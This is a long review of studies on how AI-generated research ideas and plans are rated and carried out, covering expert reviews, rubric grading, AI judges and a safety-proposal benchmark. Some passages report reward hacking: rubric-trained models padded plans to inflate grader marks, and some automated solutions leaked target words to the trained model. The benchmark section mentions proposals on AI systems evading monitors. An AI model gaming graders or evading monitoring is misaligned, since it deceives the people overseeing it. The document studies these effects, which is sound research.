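*Differential Confidence Mapping* is an AI-generated idea, one of eight randomly selected projects that the team published. It addresses language models' tendency to sound sure of wrong answers. It proposed showing a model two questions, such as the capital of France and the third-largest city in France, and asking which it was more confident of answering correctly. Many such comparisons would produce a map of the model's confidence, and a new question's position on the map would determine how much to correct the model's stated confidence. Reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty and excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

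The researcher who carried it out had one model write easier and harder variants of quiz questions, and had a second model, GPT-4o, answer them and rate its confidence. A program turned the ratings into a map. Each new question then lost some of its stated confidence, depending on its distance d from the nearest point on the map:

corrected confidence = stated confidence − exp(−α × d).

The researcher tried several values of α and settled on 1,000 and 1,100. With α at 1,000, a question at a distance of 0.01 loses less than 0.0001, so the map probably left most answers almost unchanged. The results fit this explanation. With α at 1,100, the method had the same accuracy (81.4%) and average squared error in its confidence (0.151) as a standard correction that needs no map. Asking the model each question several times and counting how often its answers agreed did slightly better on both. The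 new method came first only on a measure of accuracy that lets the model skip questions it is unsure of, and it lost that lead when α was 1,000.

The idea didn't work, and reviewers of the finished paper scored it 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall. Its novelty score rose slightly, to 6.3.

The formula, which wasn't in the proposal, may partly explain the poor result. The proposal's only instruction for the correction step was to develop a method that used the map, and a different researcher might have found a better method. Still, leaving the central step open weakens a plan, and this is easy to overlook in a proposal with nine numbered steps and a fallback.

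By contrast, the effectiveness score for a human idea from the same selection rose from a low 4.0 before execution to 7.0 after. The idea was to use several copies of a language model to make a chatbot behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, with one copy sorting the questions and another checking the answers.

### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments to see what had changed. Reviewers of the proposals often wrote as if the method would work, or said their verdict depended on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished projects nearly always discussed the measured results. For example, one AI-generated idea for making chatbots more empathetic barely improved on a basic prompt for empathy.

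They also noticed weak comparisons, unusual measures of success and high running costs. A careful reader could have found some of these problems in the proposals, which listed the planned comparisons and measures. Other problems, such as a method that didn't work, could be found only by running the experiment.

The AI ideas probably looked so much better before they were carried out because reviewers shared an error, giving the proposals credit for results that never came. Random disagreements among reviewers can't explain the difference, because they largely cancel out in a group average.

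### How much of the drop is real

Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored above the average for Claude's choices in the first study (5.38 against 4.83), while the human ideas had scored slightly below the average for human ideas (4.60 against 4.69). New reviewers would probably have scored these AI ideas lower even if nobody had carried them out.

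An upper estimate assumes that each group would have returned fully to its earlier average. The table compares that shift with the observed difference between the drops for AI and human ideas.

| Measure | Observed difference between the drops | Part that regression could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.65 |

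By this estimate, regression could explain nearly half of the result for the overall score but only a tenth of the result for novelty. The rest of the overall difference may or may not be statistically significant.

Changes made during execution explain less of the drop. Participants made about three changes per idea in both groups, mostly to datasets, models and the wording of prompts. However, six AI proposals included plans to recruit people to judge the results, and participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of these proposals, on making models adapt to different cultures, had excited reviewers partly because native speakers would rate the answers. After execution, a reviewer complained that no human had checked them. When the team left out these six ideas, the remaining AI ideas still dropped by 2.0 points overall. Reviewers also found the papers in both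 groups about equally faithful to the original ideas.

However, participants with human ideas worked 113 hours on average, compared with 94 for those with AI ideas. The extra time may have helped the human ideas, but code quality was the same in both groups. Some people may also have quit because their project was going badly, although the team attributes all but one of the 23 withdrawals to personal reasons. The other participant withdrew because the idea was too vague to carry out, and excluding that idea may have made its group's results look better.

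The blinding may not have been perfect either. The published paper on *Differential Confidence Mapping* credits an AI system with the idea, and if the reviewers' copy included that note, they knew the idea was AI-generated.

The study covers only small projects on prompting that one person could finish in three months. An idea that needs a year of data collection might fare differently. The final scores are also still opinions. The effectiveness score draws on measured results, but excitement is as much a matter of taste after execution as before. The study didn't track whether anyone later used the methods.

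Even with these limits, the design comes much closer to measuring usefulness than the first study did, because it estimates what happens when a researcher works on an AI idea instead of a human one. Using an AI idea saves the 5.5 hours it takes to write a proposal, but carrying out the idea takes about 100 hours, so a small difference in quality can easily matter more than the time saved.

We can't learn much from these results about how good AI ideas are now, because all the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. We can learn more about the ratings. Experts who spent half an hour on each proposal rated the AI ideas clearly higher, but that lead disappeared once people had carried the ideas out.

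### Software that carries out the ideas

People can test only a few dozen ideas when each one takes a hundred hours. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the testing in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model turns each written idea into changes to an existing program, and the system runs the experiment and returns a score. The team used it on two problems with numerical goals. One was to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as little time as possible, and the other was to raise a model's accuracy on maths problems through further training.

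Most of the ideas ran. On the maths task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got a valid result from 84% of its own ideas, while GPT-5 got one from 42% of the same ideas. A failed run can therefore be due to the system that carried out the idea as much as to the idea itself.

The models then used the results to propose new ideas over ten rounds, partly by combining ideas that had worked. On the maths task, they raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the speed task, they cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

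The maths record came in an early round, after Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler algorithm worked better and tuned that algorithm's settings. It was the best of about 500 ideas scored on the same set of questions, so it was probably partly luck. The same goes for the best student's score. Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving with more rounds, whereas the other two models soon levelled off.

The team also tried using the experimental results as a training reward. This improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. During early development, some solutions let the model being trained see the words it was supposed to predict. To prevent this, the team wrote a final test in which the trained model has to predict one word at a time.

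Automatic execution takes reviewers' opinions out of the final score, but only when the goal can be measured as a number. Researchers can't use it to judge whether faster training is a problem worth working on. It also takes a lot of computing, which other researchers are trying to avoid by having models predict which of two ideas will work.

Comparisons with people are also unfair if only the AI system can learn from its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents carried out 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for fixing known faults in AI systems' behaviour. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The team therefore treated their findings mainly as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose how to measure a fault, AI agents search for promising methods and people refine those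 methods.

### Ideas from newer models

Newer models don't do better in blind review when their proposals are compared with published research. *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compared proposals from six models, four of them released in 2026, with human papers from the same year. Reviewers scored the AI proposals lower on most measures, by as much as 26 points out of 100.

The human work was much stronger here than in the 2024 study, which may explain the apparent reversal of that study's result. It consisted of finished research rather than mostly ideas that people had thought up for the study. The reviewers also labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated more often than the human papers, by 46 to 49 percentage points, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

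Another approach is to check whether AI systems make the same decisions as human researchers. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) had AI agents propose ideas from the literature behind real papers, then used a checklist to compare those ideas with what the human researchers had done. For the best idea per paper, 42% of the checklist items about the research problem matched, but only 12% of those about the method. A different method isn't necessarily worse, however. Two human teams with the same reading list would also make different choices, and it is hard to say whether 12% is low without knowing how much those choices would differ.

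Neither approach reveals whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of idea, because a reviewer who reads one proposal doesn't see the others. The first Stanford study showed a sign of this repetition, as only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that Claude generated for each topic were distinct.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications* with ideas proposed by nine language models. A language model first extracted each paper's central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. The nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed an idea of its own. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used, with seven categories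 for each.

The AI ideas clustered in a few categories. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas aimed to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 23% and 39% used a method that merged existing approaches, compared with 5% of the human ideas. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models and found that human researchers were about ten times as likely as those models to propose replacing one specific part of an existing method.

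They measured the difference between each model's ideas and the human ones with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. This is the fraction of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the human pattern. When ideas were sorted by kind of gap, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest to the human pattern, at 0.35, and GPT-OSS-120B was the furthest, at 0.52.

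Reasoning at length before answering moved two models' ideas further from the human pattern. The share of ideas that connected separate work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 52% to 59% for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved their ideas further from the human pattern.

The comparison is uneven because the human ideas had survived months of work and peer review, while each model had one attempt. The models were also instructed to find gaps across the supplied papers, which may have encouraged ideas that connect those papers, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other wordings. The sorting seems sound, since GPT-5.4-mini's labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers (kappa of 0.84 for the gap and 0.81 for the method).

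Individual ideas can still be good when the range is narrow. Connecting two fields can be excellent research, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones. The narrow range becomes a problem when many people use the same few models. If fifty laboratories each ask for one idea and rate it highly, half of them could be about to try much the same thing, and the ratings wouldn't show it.

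*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found a similar pattern across twelve scientific fields. AI ideas had an average distance of 0.32 from the papers used as their starting point, while later human papers citing those same papers averaged 0.41. Some of that difference may come from execution, because human researchers often change direction when an experiment surprises them, and the AI ideas hadn't yet been through any experiments.

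## Research plans graded by experts, rubrics and AI reviewers

Carrying out a single research idea can take a hundred hours, so many researchers judge AI-written plans without carrying them out. They can still judge far more carefully than a user clicking a thumbs-up button. Experts can spend most of an hour on each comparison, and a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria, can focus them on particular points. An AI judge, a language model that grades other texts, can apply the rubric to thousands of plans.

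In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), a team based largely at Meta, used experts, rubrics and AI reviewers to grade research plans. They trained a language model to write better plans without carrying out any of them.

### How a published paper becomes a marking scheme

Experts are too expensive to write thousands of research goals and marking schemes, so the team extracted both from published papers:

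1. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads a paper and picks out up to three insights that helped the researchers solve their problem.
2. For each insight, it describes the problem the researchers faced beforehand as a research goal with constraints. It also writes fifteen criteria for a good plan and a reference solution that summarises what the researchers did.
3. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, checks this material, cuts the fifteen criteria to ten and keeps the best goal from each paper.

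The resulting dataset, ResearchPlanGen, covers machine learning, medicine and recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. The machine-learning part has 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing. One goal is to build a system that automatically improves the instructions language models read before using a software tool. Some of its ten criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation, and others cover things the goal leaves out, such as how the system determines when to stop revising.

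The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans for it. A copy of the same model that stays unchanged during training grades the plans using the rubric and the reference solution. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses. For each rubric criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part should cover the whole criterion, be specific, have no overlooked flaws, give good reasons, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violations of these guidelines.

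reward = (satisfied criteria / all criteria) − format penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies six of the ten criteria earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like those that scored above the average of their group of eight. The word limit matters because a longer plan will address more criteria by chance, and AI judges tend to rate long answers higher.

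Goel and colleagues argue that a model can learn from its own marks because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one without the list. A supervisor can similarly find faults in a student's plan before any experiment is run. The marks don't have to be exact, as long as better plans usually get higher marks.

### What 225 hours of expert time bought

To find out whether they did, the team recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 test goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. They had 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total. Because the team had caught one rater using a language model to do the work in an earlier pilot, they hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot.

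| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to an average graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sounder and more thorough | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 adds a comparison with a much larger model, Grok 4. Experts preferred the small trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals.

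The experts' most useful findings are in the last two rows of the table. They found that training had made the plans more thorough but also harder to carry out, so a laboratory with one student and a small budget might be better off with the original model. A thumbs-up would have recorded only that the plans had improved. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated five AI proposals, and feasibility was again the weak point, averaging 2.80 out of 5 compared with 3.57 for novelty.

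Even with 45 minutes per comparison, the ratings gave little certainty about individual plans. The three raters were unanimous on only 33 goals, 31 of them in favour of the trained model. If every rater had had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals, 34 of them in its favour. Tied scores make the comparison rough, but there is little sign that the raters agreed about particular plans beyond a general preference for the trained model's. As in the Stanford studies, ratings can show a difference between groups even when they give little information about single items.

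The experts also rated the rubrics and judged 84% of the criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan. This is good evidence that the extraction works, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are complete, since the experts scored the listed criteria and did not have to write down any that were missing.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out the plans. They relied on expert preferences, which they consider a useful proxy when AI assists human researchers. The 73.4% figure for better research outcomes is therefore a forecast. The Stanford reviewers also made forecasts, but these hardly predicted which projects would do well.

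### AI judges in place of experts

The team could run the expert study only once, and only for machine learning. For medicine and the preprints, they used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. The expert study shows how well these AI judges can replace human experts.

By majority vote, the three AI judges chose the same plan as the majority of experts for 69% of goals. A judge that always chose the trained model's plan would have done about as well, because the experts mostly preferred that model. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.297 for the panel. GPT-5 alone did better than the panel, at 0.44, while Gemini scored 0.27 and Claude 0.08.

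The AI judges were also much stricter than the experts about individual criteria. They agreed with at least 89% of the experts' failing grades but only 22% to 49% of their passing grades. This gap may be partly due to the experts, who were told to fail a criterion for any weakness but tended to pass it if the plan addressed it at all.

In medicine and the preprints, Goel and colleagues report relative improvements of 12% to 22%, measured by the AI judges' rubric marks. Their appendix gives reason for caution, because whether training helped in medicine depends on the judge and, for Claude Sonnet 4, on whether it used the rubric. When Claude marked the medical plans with the rubric, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 38.8% for the original model to 43.5% for the trained one. When it simply picked the better of two plans, it chose the trained model's only 28.5% of the time, while GPT-5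 and Gemini chose it 61% and 69% of the time.

### Where the training grader went wrong

During training, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4 mark the plans regularly. Its marks and the frozen copy's both rose for roughly the first 120 steps. After that, only the frozen copy's marks kept rising. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the marks from the frozen copy, the weaker grader. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

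The two graders' marks differed most clearly on cost and effort. The plans were becoming more efficient according to the frozen copy's marks, but less efficient according to Claude's. The experts' judgment of feasibility supports Claude's marks.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why such a split is informative even though the stronger grader can be wrong too. If one grader always scores ten points too high, the two curves stay ten points apart. A fixed bias can't make one curve rise while the other falls, so the model must have started fitting its answers to the grader that trains it. The check fails if both graders increasingly reward the same empty detail, because their curves then rise together.

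Training a model with rubrics can do much more damage than adding surplus detail. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained this way to answer medical questions. Its coverage of the points on the rubric rose by five percentage points, but the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28 points, to less than half the starting level. Two AI judges then compared its answers with the original model's without using a rubric. One preferred the original model in about two thirds of pairs, and the other preferred it in nearly all of them.

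The reward in that experiment added up points for what an answer contained, so adding material could raise the score even if it didn't suit the patient. The seven guidelines of Goel and colleagues are meant to prevent this, since a needlessly expensive step should make the plan fail a criterion. But the grader still has to recognise that the step is needless, and Qwen3-30B was poor at that.

### What a rubric cannot see

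AI judges do much better when the questions are narrower. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) built a test from 200 papers presented at ICML 2025. A model writes a plan from the idea behind a paper, and an AI judge answers yes-or-no questions about the plan, such as whether it cites a certain paper or similar work.

To check the judges, the team had people answer the same questions for ten plans. The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.49 for random answers. F1 combines the share of a judge's yes answers that are correct with the share of the true yes answers it finds, and 1 is perfect. The test was small, with ten plans based on five papers, but the high score is plausible because whether a plan cites a paper is a fairly clear-cut question, much more so than whether it has overlooked flaws.

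A drawback of the narrow questions is that they mostly measure how much a plan overlaps with one published paper. For example, GPT-5 planned a study of whether jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse, produce good answers. The plan lost one mark for citing different papers on jailbreaks from the one in the question, and another for not analysing whether jailbreaks do more damage on harder tasks. That analysis would be a sensible addition, but a good study could do without it.

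Here too, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher when they could write longer plans, but GPT-5 still came first when Huang and colleagues limited the length.

A result from Goel and colleagues shows how much a rubric mark depends on the write-up. Their reference solutions summarised what researchers had done in projects accepted by leading conferences. Claude Sonnet 4 graded these summaries as meeting only 24% of the criteria. Plans from a model with four billion parameters, trained with rubric rewards, met 30%. The summaries probably scored lower because Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote them, left out important details.

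The plan for the nap study was clear and complete, so it would probably do well on a rubric. A criterion about the test's difficulty would help, because the psychologist might then think about it. But the plan could meet that criterion by promising a test of suitable difficulty, and the grader could not know that the test would turn out too easy.

### Physics proposals scored by people and by AI systems

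Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, had people and AI systems grade the same proposals with the same rubric. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote one proposal, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek wrote one each. The 32 proposals were a page long, with at most five steps and fewer than 300 words for the methods. ChatGPT corrected the grammar in the human-written proposals so that small mistakes wouldn't reveal that a person had written them.

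Four physicists and two newer AI systems then scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on four aspects, without knowing who had written it.

| Reviewer | Average for human-written proposals | Average for AI-written proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The AI reviewers in this study gave the human-written proposals about the same scores as the physicists did, so general leniency can't explain their scores. AI reviewers are often lenient in other settings, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that they rate papers higher than human reviewers do. The AI reviewers in this study also didn't favour their own maker's models, since Claude Opus 4.8 gave ChatGPT's proposals 4.63 and Claude's 4.25.

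The tie in the physicists' scores is less certain than the AI reviewers' preference for the AI-written proposals, which held in all eight projects. With only eight human proposals, the average score for those proposals could easily be off by nearly half a point. The physicists preferred the human proposal in five projects, but one unusually thin human plan, on black holes and gravitational waves, scored only 2.4 and pulled the human average down.

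Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between the human proposal's score and the AI proposals' lead in the same project. Much of this is arithmetic, since the lead is the AI score minus the human score and so grows as the human score falls. The correlation still shows that the result depends heavily on how much effort each human writer made.

### Bias or a different standard

Liu and colleagues call the AI reviewers' preference a pro-AI bias, but the AI reviewers may have valued different things from the physicists. The physicists were suspicious of plans that looked "too clean", with round-number timelines and irrelevant tools. The AI reviewers noticed similar features, such as exhaustive lists of tools and a standard step for managing risks, and took them as signs of AI authorship, but still gave these proposals high scores. Those scores were partly justified under the rubric,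 which gives top marks to plans that specify their data, software and computing needs and address risks. A reviewer who applies the rubric literally has to give credit for a stock sentence about risks, while a physicist who has watched projects fail may ignore that sentence.

If this were the whole explanation, the two groups should disagree about lists and presentation but agree about methods. The scores for each aspect show how much higher each group rated the AI-written proposals.

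| Aspect | Lead of AI-written proposals, physicists | Lead of AI-written proposals, AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resources and tools | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Suitability of the methods | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The AI reviewers' preference was strongest on structure and tools, as you would expect from a literal reading of the rubric. But they and the physicists disagreed almost as much about methods, where the physicists leaned towards the human proposals. Perhaps polished writing also led the AI reviewers to rate the methods higher.

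The AI reviewers could also have favoured AI proposals because they recognised them. Both correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written each of the 32 proposals, whereas the physicists recognised 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones. But recognition is probably not the main cause, since a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed a third of the AI proposals and still scored them half a point higher than the human ones. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested the effect of the label alone by giving models the same human-written text under different filenames. The filename made some difference, but less than earlier studies had found for models judging their own writing, and the direction of the effect was unclear. The AI proposals' steady lead of nearly a point is therefore more likely to come from the writing than from the label.

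The physicists' scores could also be biased. They guessed who had written each proposal before scoring it, so they may have marked down proposals they suspected were AI-written. They also co-wrote the paper. Some proposals contained hints, such as the name of an instrument linked to a particular institute, that could have helped the physicists recognise a colleague's work.

Agreement with human scores doesn't rule out bias in an AI reviewer. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 504 conference papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aligned with the human reviewers slightly better than they aligned with one another (0.88 against 0.84), but the paper notes that such a model may still prefer certain kinds of language. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), people re-examined the 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had most favoured the AI-written one. They chose the human-written paper 57%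 of the time and the AI-written paper 33% of the time. That difference, 17 judgements against 10, could be chance, and one would expect AI reviewers to have made mistakes in the most extreme cases.

Three hundred words are enough to name the steps of a project, but hardly enough to justify a sample size or explain what to do if the second step fails, so people who work on the topic every day have little room to use their knowledge. With fifteen pages, the experts might outperform the AI systems, or the AI systems might do better because graduate students might tire. The scores also concern only the planning, because the ideas came from human experts in every case.

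To decide which group of reviewers was right, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which ones worked. Even without that answer, a funding agency that used AI reviewers like these would give applicants a good reason to let AI write their proposals. The US National Institutes of Health already forbids its reviewers to use generative AI to analyse grant applications.

### When two experts see different plans

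Liu and colleagues note that the four physicists often disagreed with one another. Disagreement was even worse in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, a study of cancer research by Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026). They work for AIPOCH, a Singapore company that maintains a package of instructions and analysis tools for AI agents doing medical research, and wanted to know whether the package led to better plans.

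The task was to plan a search for a set of genes whose activity predicts which lung-cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Six models produced 21 plans and analyses, 12 with the package and 9 without. Two experts scored them all from 1 to 7 without knowing which was which. The average was 5.50 with the package and 5.11 without, a difference of 0.39 that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.90). The two experts' scores for the same plan differed by 0.67 on average.

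The intraclass correlation for a single expert was −0.15. A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of it from a small sample can be, when two scores for the same plan differ more than the overall spread of scores would suggest. One expert's overall score didn't help predict the other's, and averaging the two didn't improve reliability (−0.36).

Even careful experts could have agreed this little if all 21 plans were about equally good. Yao and colleagues also mention the untested rating scale, the raters' lack of training and the real ambiguity of such plans. They recommend more experts, practice examples and consensus review, in which raters discuss their differences. A larger sample would also help. If the true difference is as big as the observed one, a study would need about thirty plans in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

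Four reviewers with a biomedical background but no special expertise in the subject also scored the plans. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised these reviewers' scores by 1.68 points but did not raise the experts' scores. This comparison is based on only three plans, but it is consistent with the package making the plans easier to read without improving the science.

Neither group checked whether the proposed genes had anything to do with immunotherapy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a clear and complete plan may propose a biologically weak set of genes, while a messy one may contain a good lead. To tell the weak proposals from the good ones, someone would have to run the analysis and test the genes on data from other patients. The experts could not have done so by spending more hours reading the plans.

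## Researchers who discussed their ratings of AI safety proposals

Yao and colleagues, whose two cancer experts hardly agreed, recommended having raters discuss their differences. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried this with ten researchers in AI safety, the field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) tests whether language models prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers. To build it, they first had to find out when researchers agree.

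### How the researchers rated the proposals

The team started from 93 human-written proposals for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, in which two fellows work on a project for four months. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted each proposal. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. One was how to anticipate attacks from an AI system that secretly works against its overseers, when existing tests cover only the attacks that people have thought of.

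Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of AI grading cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. Each is about 280 words long and contains a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach. One proposal for the question above is to measure whether an AI system evades its monitors more often when it can see traces of the monitoring, such as delays.

The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them rated the proposals for each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They were told to judge the idea itself, not how well it answered the question.

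The researchers worked through the questions in groups of five:

1. Each researcher spent 90 minutes rating the fifteen proposals alone.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for 60 minutes.
3. Each researcher then revised their own scores and confidence.

That comes to ten minutes per proposal, six of which each researcher spent alone. This is far more time than a thumbs-up takes, but much less than the 45 minutes experts had for each comparison in the study by Goel and colleagues.

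### Agreement with people outside the discussion

Two people who talk for an hour will probably agree more afterwards. This could be because one pointed out a mistake or because the more forceful one prevailed. To tell these apart, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had rated the same proposals but hadn't heard the conversation. Agreement with the other pair should rise on average if the discussion corrected a misreading, but not if one researcher just gave in to the other. The check can't reveal a bias that all four researchers share.

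The table shows how often researchers agreed with the other pair about which of two proposals for the same question was better. It leaves out ties, so guessing would give about 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement. Across all confidence levels, agreement went from 53% to 49%, which is no real change. Among confident ratings made without discussion, it was only 59%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among researchers who were strongly confident after discussion.

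Discussion may therefore have improved researchers' sense of when to trust their scores more than it improved the scores themselves. Someone who discovers that they misread a proposal might lower their confidence but barely change the score. The number of strong-confidence comparisons did fall, from 70 to 58, while agreement among the less confident ratings got worse.

The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the rise from 59% to 68% would run from about −7 to 26 percentage points if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because the same people and proposals appear repeatedly. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, with 62% agreement, hardly more than the 59% for all of their ratings before discussion. The other six who reported strong confidence averaged 75%, but on only 28 comparisons.

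Two raters are usually more reliable than one even if they never speak, so Baig and colleagues also tested averaging. They took the strong-confidence ratings from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging, and the team concludes that discussion added something new. That is plausible, but the confident researcher's partner may have been unsure, and the 57% comes from 44 comparisons.

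Near-chance agreement doesn't mean that the researchers had no insight. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability p, making errors independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If researchers make errors independently, those who are right 62% of the time should agree 53% of the time, and those who are right 87% of the time should agree 77% of the time. If they share errors, the same agreement rates mean they are right less often.

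Other studies have found similarly low agreement. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts who compared the same AI-generated research ideas agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Raters choosing between research proposals in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, a statistic related to kappa and measured on the same scale. Two experts who scored 50 AI-written proposals in *IdeaScientist* (2026) agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.56.

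### What the researchers disagreed about

The team's recordings of the discussions can show why careful people rank the same proposals differently. Fable 5, a newer Claude model, summarised 129 disagreements from the transcripts and sorted them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weighing of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
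| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The shares are approximate because a model also devised the categories. About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, earlier work that a rater didn't know about, or confusing text. A short conversation can often clear these up, but so could a slower reading or a better-written proposal.

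The two largest causes are harder to address. When two researchers have different expectations of a technique, an hour of discussion usually can't show who is right, though an experiment could. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies keep raters to their own narrow specialities, where their expectations should be better informed.

When researchers disagree because they weigh criteria differently, there may be no fact that would settle the matter. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, calling it the simplest first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and cited related research. They agreed to disagree, and their rankings barely changed. A funder could prevent such disputes by fixing the weight of novelty in advance, but agreement would rise only because the funder had made the decision for everyone.

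### From 135 proposals to 92 clear pairs

For the final test, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. That researcher's preference is the label a model has to predict. Most pairs combine proposals for different questions, which is possible because all proposals were scored on the same scale from 1 to 5. One proposal appeared in 40 of the initial 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

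The estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%. For many of them, no single researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so the team drew one outside score at random for each proposal and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. Because some raters are harsher than others, this method probably understates agreement slightly. Agreement was 83% on pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but these made up only 50 of the 92 pairs. Without the four most frequent proposals, agreement falls to about 70%.

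Counting only comparisons with strong confidence and a two-point gap keeps the easy cases. After discussion, researchers made 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question that could be checked against the other pair, and only 18 of these (about 6%) met both conditions. Scores of 2 and 3 made up 72% of all scores, so a typical choice was between two middling proposals, where the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. The 77% figure therefore doesn't show how reliably a panel would rank the proposals in an ordinary funding round.

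Keeping only clear cases is still a sensible way to build a test. The filter uses one researcher's confidence and scores, regardless of whether the others agreed, so it doesn't guarantee agreement. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside scores contradicted the label.

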